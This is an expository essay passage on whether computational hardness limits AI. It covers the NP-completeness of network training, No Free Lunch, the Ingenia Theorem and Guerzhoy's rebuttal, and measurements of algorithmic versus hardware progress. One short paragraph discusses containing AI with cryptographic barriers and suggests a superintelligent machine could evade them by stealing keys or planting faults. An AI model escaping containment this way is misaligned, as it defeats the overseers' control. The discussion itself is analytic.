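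The combinatorial explosion is real, and no computer has searched the whole of chess. But in 1997, 24 years after Lighthill's report, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It searched a limited number of moves ahead and then estimated who was winning, using rules that its developers had largely supplied. AlphaGo Zero later mastered Go, which has far more possible games than chess, without any human rules of thumb. It started with only the rules of the game and learned to judge positions by playing against itself, and within three days it was far stronger than any person. Lighthill was right that search needs knowledge of the particular problem, but he did not foresee that a general learning method could acquire that knowledge by itself.

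### A three-node network

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that a problem in training neural networks is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. The problem is to decide, given a set of examples labelled plus or minus, whether any weights let a network classify them all correctly. The network has n inputs, two hidden nodes and one output node, and each of the three nodes works like a perceptron.

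Their proof translates another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a training task. Set splitting is the problem of dividing items into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within one group. If there are three items and the subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, each item becomes a minus example with one input on (100, 010 and 001). Each subset becomes a plus example with its members' inputs on (110 and 011), and 000 is also a plus example.

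Each hidden node can cut some examples off from 000. Together, the two nodes must cut off every minus and no plus. A node that cuts off both 100 and 010 also cuts off 110, because it adds up the weights of the inputs. In the same way, a node that cut off every member of a listed subset would also cut off the plus for that subset, which isn't allowed. The items cut off by each node therefore give a valid split, in this case {2} and {1, 3}. Six extra examples rule out other ways for the network to succeed. A fast method that always trained this network could also be used to split sets and solve every other problem in NP fast.

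Blum and Rivest noted that back-propagation was very slow in practice, and thought their theorem supported the view that training is intrinsically difficult. But they also said that a task that is hard for one network might be easy for another, or easy if the inputs were encoded differently. For example, training their network is still NP-complete when the output node computes XOR, but a single perceptron can learn to classify the same examples in polynomial time if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. The proof that a single perceptron cannot compute XOR no longer applies with these extra inputs, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise.

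Developers have mostly avoided the difficulty in a similar way, by using bigger networks. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014) reports that networks larger than a task requires are easier to train, and that sufficiently oversized ones have many best settings, which are generally easy to find. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) extends Blum and Rivest's theorem to ReLU nodes, which are common in modern networks, but it also gives a polynomial-time training method for networks with as many first-layer nodes as training examples. The hardness proofs in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) likewise apply to networks with far fewer nodes than examples.

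Size does not explain everything, because large language models usually train on far more text than they could fit perfectly. Their developers accept an imperfect fit, which the theorem does not rule out. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest network for a job is NP-hard even with a single input, but developers rarely need the smallest one. The Ingenia Theorem, a more recent claim about learning human-level behaviour from data, also relies on NP-hardness.

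### No Free Lunch

David Wolpert's No Free Lunch theorems seem to rule out general intelligence. As Brcic and Yampolskiy summarise them, they imply that all learning methods perform equally well if every possible problem is equally likely.

For example, suppose a program is given the first two digits of a three-digit sequence, where each digit is 0 or 1, and has to predict the third. If the first two digits are 1, 1, the full sequence is either 110 or 111, so any prediction is right in one case and wrong in the other. The same is true of the other three beginnings. Every program therefore scores 50 percent on average over all eight sequences, including one designed to be as bad as possible.

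François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, cited the No Free Lunch theorem in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view, an octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human, so adjusting the brain alone cannot make a mind arbitrarily intelligent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has long argued that an intelligence explosion is possible, answered within weeks in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He pointed out that a world in which all sequences are equally likely has no patterns to learn. Even after a thousand heads in a row, the next toss would be equally likely to land heads or tails. The real world does have patterns, and some methods detect more of them than others.

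Yudkowsky's example is Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads on the next toss as 5/6. If a coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, the rule's estimate will come close to that figure within a couple of hundred tosses, and the rule works just as well on a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time. Even on a fair coin, where there is nothing to learn, it does hardly any worse than always predicting 50 percent. A program that always predicts 73 percent works well only on the first coin. A person is more general still than Laplace's rule, and will notice that heads and tails are alternating, which the rule cannot.

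This seems a decisive answer to the argument from No Free Lunch. Every learner has to favour some patterns over others, as Chollet says, but that includes people, who have still been able to walk on the Moon.

### Chollet's other arguments

Chollet had better arguments that do not depend on a theorem. He observed that people with exceptional IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world, and inferred that a superhuman brain in an ordinary human situation would not either. Yudkowsky replied that differences in intelligence between people are very small compared with the differences that are possible. By Chollet's reasoning, if the cleverest chimpanzee could not build a rocket, no human could either. The comparison refutes Chollet's inference, but it does not establish how much a given increase in intelligence above human level would achieve.

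Chollet also stressed experience and culture, arguing that children who grow up in the wild do not acquire language and that no individual could build an AI without civilisation's accumulated tools. He expected that future AIs, like individual people, would be unable to develop something greater than themselves. Yudkowsky countered that needing some experience is different from needing decades of it, and cited AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed a civilisation's knowledge of Go in three days. AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence against any general rule that one system cannot outdo a civilisation. But Go has exact rules, and practice games cost almost nothing and end with a clear result, whereas a research idea may need an expensive experiment.

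Chollet's most serious argument was that civilisation already improves its own problem-solving, yet scientific progress has been roughly linear, because when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the world economy, which has grown exponentially. He largely accepted Chollet's description of science in recent decades, but blamed the linear progress on human bureaucracy. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but disputed that scientific progress has been linear. He argued in *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that science has been accelerating because scientists use its products, such as computer simulations, to make further discoveries.

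Neither side offered much data. The world economy is a doubtful model for AI improving itself, since population and capital grew along with it. Yudkowsky also supposed that making AI researchers think a thousand times faster might speed up progress by a factor of 50. He was sensible to allow for the slower pace of experiments, but the factor of 50 is a guess.

### Limits that bind any intelligence

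Some problems are too large for any machine to solve by trying every possibility. A standard modern cipher with a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer that checked a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to check them all, and each extra bit in the key doubles the time.

Cryptographers need a problem that is hard for almost every randomly chosen key, so they cannot rely on NP-hardness, which concerns only the worst case. A nearly correct key must also be no help to an attacker. With a well-designed cipher, a key that has 127 of its 128 bits right produces gibberish. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use have no shortcut, and a large quantum computer would break some of them. The one-time pad uses a random key that is as long as the message and never used twice. Every message of that length fits the coded text equally well,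 so even unlimited intelligence could not tell which one the sender wrote.

Pebblebed suggests building barriers around AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do against attackers. But real attackers usually get around these problems instead of solving them. Branwen lists methods that the US National Security Agency has used, including stealing keys, planting faults in equipment before delivery and collecting data where it isn't encrypted. A superintelligent machine would presumably try the same methods, so it might still get the information it wanted without breaking strong encryption.

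Hardness of this kind would stop AI from improving only if the search for better designs were like guessing a key, where a nearly correct guess is no more useful than any other wrong one. In AI research so far, a slightly better training method has given a slightly better model, so researchers can work towards a good design in stages, much as the tour-finding programs work towards a short route.

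## The claimed proof that human-level intelligence cannot be learned from data

Earlier hardness results for training apply to particular kinds of neural network, so developers can often avoid them by using a different kind. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove the Ingenia Theorem, which states that no learning method can produce human-level AI in a realistic amount of time by training on human behaviour. If the proof is correct, human-level ability is intractable in the mathematical sense, at least by the approach many AI companies have taken.

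The six researchers work in cognitive science, computer science and philosophy. Unlike Lucas or Landgrebe and Smith, they grant that human thought is a form of computation, or that scientists can understand it as one. They therefore accept that a program with human abilities could exist, and deny only that anyone can find it by learning from data. More broadly, they want to persuade cognitive scientists to use computing to build theories of the mind, and to stop treating trained networks as minds.

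### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Dr. Ingenia can keep drawing examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, irrelevant details or sampling bias, unlike the text that real companies collect from the internet. Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method free of charge, including methods that nobody has invented yet, and knows in advance that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues chose these favorable conditions because they reason that a task that is infeasible under them must also be infeasible under worse ones.

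They call the task AI-by-Learning. A situation is a string of n binary digits, so n measures how much detail a situation can contain. A behaviour is a string of m digits. The examples come from a distribution D, which fixes how likely each pair of situation and behaviour is. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, for an algorithm A that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

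The symbols mean the following:

- s is a situation drawn at random from D, and A(s) is what the algorithm does in it.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that people might show in situation s.
- |B_s| / |B| is the number of human-like behaviours divided by the number of all behaviours, which is the chance that a random behaviour happens to be human-like.
- ε(n) is the margin by which the algorithm has to beat chance.

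The learning method only has to produce such an algorithm with probability δ(n) or more. Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but they must be "non-negligible", which means that for some fixed power d they are at least 1/nᵈ once n is large.

This is a very low bar. Suppose there are eight possible behaviours, two of which are human-like in any given situation, and n is 400. An algorithm that picks at random is human-like 25 percent of the time. If ε(n) and δ(n) are both 1/n, Dr. Ingenia needs an algorithm that is human-like 25.25 percent of the time, and the learning method can fail to find one in 399 out of 400 attempts.

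K represents the memory available for storing the program, and Dr. Ingenia can increase it by buying more. The programming language must be able to express at least simple neural networks, logical circuits or something equivalent. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that every program in the language runs quickly, so any difficulty comes from finding the right one.

### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

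Blum and Rivest proved their theorem about three-node networks by showing that a fast training method would also solve a problem that theorists already knew to be hard. Van Rooij and colleagues use the same strategy with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples (x, y), where x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single digit. The solver also receives a number k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

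- Perfect: some fast program of length k or less predicts y from x every time.
- Chance: no program of length k or less, however slow, predicts y with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The task is to say which case holds. If n is 400 and c is 1/2, the limit in the chance case is 1/2 + 1/2²⁰, or about 50.0001 percent. Telling this from 100 percent is difficult because the solver sees only the examples and not the program.

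Encryption illustrates the difficulty. Suppose someone encrypts each x with a secret key and lets y be one digit of the result. A short program that contains the key predicts y perfectly, but to anyone without the key the values of y look like coin tosses. The solver has to tell such examples from ones where y really is a coin toss. The theorist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, even one that makes random choices.

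The proof of the Ingenia Theorem then runs:

1. Suppose that some fast learning method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and set K equal to k. There are only two behaviours, so chance level is one half.
3. Run M on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
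5. Answer "perfect" if that program beats one half by a non-negligible margin, and "chance" if it doesn't.

In the perfect case a good program exists, so M will find one that beats chance if the solver runs it often enough, whereas in the chance case no such program exists. Suppose again that n is 400 and that ε(n) and δ(n) are both 1/n. M then succeeds at least once in 400 runs on average, and the probability that 4,000 runs all fail is at most about 1 in 22,000. A successful run gives a program that is right at least 50.25 percent of the time. Ten million fresh examples can distinguish this from 50.0001 percent, because luck typically shifts a score on that many examples by only 0.016 percentage points.

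The number of runs and tests grows only polynomially with n, so a fast M would give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. This would contradict Hirahara's result, so no such M exists, and AI-by-Learning is intractable.

### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that machine learning might produce human-like behaviour in trivially simple situations, but that scaling this up to real life would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They call the claim that AGI is inevitable in the foreseeable future false and misleading. In their view, any system built in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy" that resembles a mind only superficially.

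They extend this conclusion to broad abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, each of which also has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They don't think it would help to build these abilities one at a time. If engineers could build and combine the parts quickly, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

The theorem covers only attempts to make an AI from examples of behaviour. Dr. Ingenia may use any method to do this. Other engineers might instead copy the structure of the brain, write a program from a theory of how people think, or let a system act and reward it when it succeeds. Van Rooij and colleagues write that nobody can automate the creation of minds, but that claim is broader than the one they set out to prove.

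The theorem is also about whether a machine behaves like people, which is different from how capable it is. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without imitating human moves, and a machine might be better than people at chemistry or computer design without behaving much like them.

Van Rooij and colleagues expect readers to object that current AI systems already seem human-like. They reply that developers either use fast training procedures or cut slow ones short, so the resulting systems must fail at AI-by-Learning. They argue that the systems seem human-like because people test them too loosely. They cite studies of speech recognition and of less common features of language in which the likeness disappeared under closer testing. They also cite a finding that some abilities seemed to emerge suddenly in larger models only because of the metric researchers chose. They complain that AI researchers assume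 a score is good because it beats the previous best.

These studies show that the systems differed from people, but the theorem's standard is much lower than matching people. A system passes if it is human-like slightly more often than a random string would be. Chatbots often give sensible answers to questions, which a random string of letters almost never does, so it is hard to believe van Rooij and colleagues' claim that current systems fail even this standard. They could correctly reply that the standard concerns how fast the margin shrinks as n grows, so success at one size does not count. But then the theorem also cannot show that a system of a given size has to fail.

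They also predict that AI will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations", however much it improves. But a system can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still have a low error rate. When n is 400 there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible situations, so an AI or a person who gets only one percent of them wrong is still wrong in more than 2³⁹³.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof uses the symbol D for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution from which a fast program could generate examples. Step 2 needs the second meaning because the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance may have nothing to do with people, so their appendix requires M to learn "regardless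 of the distribution". But a method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and useless on encrypted strings. It would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would not contradict what Hirahara proved.

If D can be any such distribution, the proof works, but it shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern a fast program can produce. According to Guerzhoy, theorists have known this in outline since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. Valiant and Michael Kearns also showed that a fast method for learning logical circuits in general would break cryptography. If D is the distribution of human behaviour, the theorem would be new and important, but van Rooij and colleagues have not proved it.

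This objection seems decisive. The proof establishes that the worst case is hard, but nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles the worst case. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one someone might make about satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be assigned true or false so that every condition on a list is met. SAT is NP-complete, but it is easy when each condition involves at most two variables. Anyone who wants to show that a particular list is hard therefore has to examine its conditions.

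The objection also undermines the idea that Dr. Ingenia's task is easier than the real one. Even with perfect data and free learning methods, Dr. Ingenia's task could be much harder, because the proof requires a method that works on everything, while real developers need one that works on human behaviour. The theorem therefore sets no lower limit on the difficulty of the real task.

### The substitution test

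Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with what they show. Each photograph takes the place of a situation, and each label takes the place of a behaviour. The proof never uses the fact that D describes people, so every step still holds. It would follow that no fast method can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet. But Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to do this in 2012.

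A defender of the theorem could say that the photographs have a fixed size, while intractability concerns what happens as n grows. Guerzhoy also mentions the remote possibility that the task is intractable and the network performed it anyway.

Neither reply works for his simpler example, telling dark images from bright ones. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 255, and an image counts as dark if its average is below 128. An image with four pixels of brightness 30, 60, 90 and 200 has an average of 95, so it is dark. A learning program can compute the average for every example and set its cutoff anywhere between the brightest dark image and the dimmest bright one. It can then go wrong only on new images whose average falls in that gap, which will be about 0.2 percent of new images after 1,000 examples. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

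The task is therefore tractable at any size. But if the two behaviours are "dark" and "bright", van Rooij and colleagues' argument would prove it intractable, so the argument must contain an error. The test does not show how hard human behaviour is to learn. It could fall anywhere between the brightness of an image, which is easy to learn, and the output of a cipher, which is hard.

### Barriers to repairing the proof

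Guerzhoy thinks a better proof is conceivable but would have to overcome three obstacles. One is defining "human-like". A theorem about the distribution of human behaviour requires a mathematical description of that distribution, and van Rooij and colleagues describe it only in words. Guerzhoy argues that human behaviour is highly structured, against the reply they might make that it is so varied that it is almost arbitrary. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for instance, and people seldom write strings that break the rules of grammar. He reports that van Rooij considers it important that the proof is limited to distributions a fast program can sample from. But this limit excludes very little, since a fast program can also produce encrypted strings.

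Another obstacle is inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. A convolutional network, the type Krizhevsky and his colleagues used, looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image. This suits photographs, because an edge or an eye can appear anywhere. The No Free Lunch theorems imply that no bias helps on average across all possible problems, but for any particular problem a computer can solve, some bias does help. A repaired proof would have to show that no bias available to engineers is good enough for learning human behaviour.

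Children make the claim harder to prove, because they learn to behave like the people around them within about 20 years, from a limited number of examples. If human thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then some computation can do this, presumably helped by evolved biases in the brain. A proof would need to show that engineers could not give a machine biases that work as well. Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find such biases, but nobody has proved that they can't.

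The last obstacle concerns the argument that some subset of human behaviour is unlearnable, even if most of it can be learned. People can follow algorithms, and some of these might scramble their input as thoroughly as a cipher does. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is so limited. They could do more with pen and paper, but the algorithm might be easy to learn if the examples included their written steps. The complicated procedures that people do carry out are also likely to be known ones, and the training data may already include programs for them.

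Leaving out the written steps could make learning impossible without showing that machines are less capable than humans. For example, no learning program can predict text encrypted with a secret one-time pad without seeing the pad, but neither can another person. Anyone who repairs the proof this way has to find a subset that is unlearnable and also matters.

### How van Rooij and Guest use the theorem in 2026

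Van Rooij and her colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. At least one early account of the theorem was more cautious than the paper's abstract. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, reported on a talk by van Rooij and described the theorem as showing that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This wording leaves open the possibility that the right assumptions would make the task easier.

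Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, treat the theorem as settled and do not mention Guerzhoy's objection. They write that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. Another of their claims is milder in the article, published in June 2026, than in the preprint. In the preprint, they write that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition and behaviour in any reliable way. In the article, they write that AI systems "cannot realistically" do so in any reliable way that extends across domains.

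In a footnote to the preprint, van Rooij and Guest allow that AI systems may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks". This is sensible and fits what such systems have done. But the proof provides no basis for the exception, because it does not distinguish narrow tasks from general ones. If it applied to human behaviour as a whole, it would also apply to labelling photographs.

Van Rooij and Guest warn psychology researchers against using AI systems in place of human participants, and against treating a trained network as a theory of how people think. The second warning does not depend on the theorem. As they point out, people could predict the tides from tables long before anyone could explain them, so a network that predicted human behaviour perfectly might still explain nothing. Experiments can determine whether chatbots can stand in for participants, even if the theorem is wrong.

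They also argue that nobody can automate cognitive science, partly because generating theories of the mind is provably intractable. If this were right and applied to other sciences, it would undermine the hope that AI will do AI research. But van Rooij and Guest say that the same limits apply to human scientists, who manage by proposing theories, many of them wrong, and examining them carefully. The theorem gives no reason why a machine could not work the same way. To show that machines will do worse than people, they would need a limit that affects only machines.

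### What a valid proof would need

A valid proof would have to start from a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. Its reduction would then have to turn each case of the known hard problem into a set of examples that, by that definition, people could have produced.

The proof would also need a family of human-like distributions. Complexity theorists study how a method's running time grows over many cases, because any single case can be solved trivially by a program that prints the answer. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some algorithm fits human behaviour. A "learning method" that ignored the data and printed this algorithm would immediately solve AI-by-Learning for that one distribution. Nobody knows how to write such a method, but a theorem about running times cannot show that nobody ever will. The family would have to be broad enough that no stored answer fits every member,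 and narrow enough that every member is recognisably human. The world's languages and cultures might supply such a family, although children learn whichever ones they grow up with.

The proof would have to show that typical members of this family are hard to learn, since a few very hard ones might never occur. To rule out human-level AI in practice, it would also have to estimate how much computation learning would take at the complexity of human life, because a method that takes exponential time can still be practical at moderate sizes, as the Held–Karp algorithm is for 30 towns. The Ingenia Theorem contains no such estimate.

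None of this shows that the task is tractable. Guerzhoy says he has not proved the opposite of the claim, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. Engineers might never find suitable biases, or might find them but be unable to afford the training.

Van Rooij and colleagues also make a fair demand of anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable. They argue that to know a search will certainly succeed, a person must have both a fast enough method and a proof that such a method exists. Companies have given no such proof. But this demand is too strict for someone who only thinks human-level AI is likely. That person can argue from the progress of existing systems, and then has to explain what caused that progress and whether those causes will last.

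## How progress divides between hardware and algorithms

AI progress has come from more training compute and from better methods. More compute takes factories, electricity and money. A better method is knowledge, which costs almost nothing to copy. If most of the progress came from hardware, it will slow when companies can no longer afford to keep multiplying their chips, but if most of it came from better methods, it could continue on the chips that already exist. The split therefore matters for tractability in the practical sense, but measurements of it are still poor.

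### Faster chips, more chips, longer runs

A model's training compute is the speed of its chips multiplied by the number of chips and the length of the training run. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each for leading models since 2018. Chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of runs by 1.53. Counted in doublings, extra chips account for about two fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter. Together, the three trends imply that training compute grew by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Epoch AI measured 4.2 directly and attributes the difference to gaps in the records.

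According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, mostly because of increased spending. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. Multiplying these rates gives growth of about 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured growth in compute.

Runs cannot keep getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that a run of more than about nine months wastes money, and that developers will reach this length around 2027. The reason is that a developer who starts early has to use older chips and methods. Suppose that chips improve 1.35-fold a year and methods threefold, so that training becomes 4.05 times as effective each year. A run of t years that must end on a fixed date starts t years before it, with technology that is worse by a factor of 4.05ᵗ. What the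 run achieves is therefore proportional to

t / 4.05ᵗ,

which is largest when t = 1/ln 4.05, or 0.715 years. That is 8.6 months, Epoch AI's central estimate. If methods improved tenfold a year, the same formula would give less than five months. Without longer runs, the trends in chip speed and chip numbers would raise compute only about 2.4-fold a year, unless developers bought chips faster to make up for it.

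### What compute does not explain

Researchers cannot measure algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from existing models. For each model they need the training compute, a capability score and a release date. If a 2025 model matches a 2023 model with a ninth of the compute, they conclude that efficiency tripled each year. The estimated efficiency gain is the part of the improvement that extra compute does not explain, so mistakes in measuring anything else distort it.

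Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes two ways to calculate the remainder. In the first, researchers choose a level of capability and draw a line through the models that reached it with less and less compute, though there are often only a handful of such models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

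Other researchers fit one equation linking compute, capability and time to all the models at once, so their results depend on the equation they choose. Ho's 2024 work assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill, an economist who also works on these estimates, has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than Ho's estimate. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

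Uncounted compute also inflates the remainder. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities and used 3 percent of the compute, but that figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. Developers can also make models look more efficient by training them to do well on benchmarks in ways that do not carry over to other work.

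Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training) and then train it further (post-training), for instance on problems whose answers a computer can check. They publish very little about how much compute post-training takes, so nobody can work out a reliable trend for it.

### Estimates from 3 to 20 times a year

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate. It used more than 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023 and tested on two standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months, which means it fell to about a third each year. The paper also found that growth in compute contributed more to performance than better algorithms did.

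Most later estimates are higher. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) got a result near the old figure, which Ho's essay gives as 3 and Cunningham and colleagues give as 3.5, but Aaron Scher of MIRI estimated about 20.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 to 3.5 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
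| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparisons | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho), 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. Scher and Anson Ho give a range they are 80 percent confident in, the range for direct comparisons is the spread of individual results, and the rest are 95 percent intervals. The first range is so wide because it uses data added after the paper came out.

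The higher central estimate, tenfold a year, is only about twice as fast as the lower one, threefold a year, because two years at threefold give a ninefold gain. The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The 2024 figure covers only pre-training, and only the period before developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Anson Ho and a colleague put the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some mathematics and science benchmarks. Ho's own estimate of tenfold a year is a judgement in which he tries to include all of this, and he says it might change from day to day.

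Scher's figure measures catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Later developers can distil from the leaders' models, which reduces the compute they need for existing capabilities without creating new ones. A high rate of catch-up is therefore better evidence of how soon others can copy the best system than of how soon a better one will appear. Distillation may not explain the whole difference, since some of the studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

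The record is steadier for GPT-2, where the training time needed to match the model has fallen 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year. This figure concerns a small, old model, but it does not depend on guesses about what companies spent. "Several times a year" seems a fair summary of all this evidence, and any more exact number deserves little weight.

The split between hardware and algorithms depends on the estimate of efficiency growth. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold (4.5 × 3). Because the factors multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by counting doublings. Compute contributes 2.17 doublings and efficiency 1.58, so compute accounts for 58 percent of the total. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead, effective compute grows 45-fold and compute's share falls to 40 percent. The evidence is not enough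 to determine which of the two has contributed more.

### How much of it is better data

"Algorithmic progress" may also be a misleading name for the remainder. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of it comes from what models train on. His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025), which is far better despite having almost the same design and training method. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 learned from a larger collection with a great deal of artificial text, much of it mathematics, code and questions close to those on benchmarks.

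Millidge admits that he argues mainly from experience. He proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute to see where the gains come from. Dwarkesh Patel and Han ran a small version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They paired seven published training recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with seven public text datasets from the same years. They trained models on these combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

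Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase. Multiplying these gains gives 44-fold, but making both changes at once gave only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Estimates that multiply the gains from individual improvements can therefore be badly wrong.

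The experiment supports Millidge for small models, but it may exaggerate the role of data in large ones. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful filtering helps it more. Many changes in model design also serve to keep very large training runs from breaking down, which doesn't benefit small runs. The results also depend on the benchmarks, which mostly use multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile, a collection that includes code, patents and scientific papers, did worse on them than the 2019 text, but it might have done better on a test of programming.

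If the gains come mainly from data, progress has different limits. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same crawl of the web, and developers can filter a fixed stock of text only so far. They can also have models write new text or pay experts to produce it, and they already spend billions of dollars a year on data. Millidge thought the need for so much expert work was a sign that current systems lack some core ability to learn, and he moved his forecast for human-level AI later. His inference is reasonable but uncertain, because better methods may eventually make this expensive work unnecessary.

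### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the improvements behind a published estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They began with a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

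Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, an earlier type of network, to Transformers, made a 7.9-fold difference. Adding generous allowances for improvements not included in the tests still left the total below a factor of 100.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and found that the advantage of the Transformer grew with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. In both types of network, loss fell towards a floor as training compute T rose. The part above the floor was roughly a/T^α for LSTMs and b/T^β for Transformers, where β was larger than α. Setting the two equal shows that an LSTM matches a Transformer trained with T operations only if it has

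k × T^(β/α − 1)

times as much compute, where k is a constant. Since β/α is more than 1, this multiple rises with T.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the training budgets of 2023, about 10²² operations. At that scale, the switch to Transformers increases efficiency by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule, which corrected how developers divided compute between larger models and more text, contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributes 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Transformers and the Chinchilla rule, the two changes whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms.

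This makes it difficult to extrapolate efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers kept training one unchanged type of Transformer on budgets that grew 4.1-fold a year, its efficiency would appear to rise by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs. Compared with a slightly simpler Transformer, its advantage would stay at a factor of two. The comparison with LSTMs would therefore show exponential progress even though nobody had discovered anything new.

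The exact numbers are uncertain. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the extrapolation covers about five powers of ten. A small error in either exponent would change the result greatly, and LSTMs might scale better if researchers spent years tuning them. The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Fogelson has written that the paper does not claim that better data explains this gap. Its measure of efficiency uses loss, and better data may improve performance on tasks in ways that loss does not capture.

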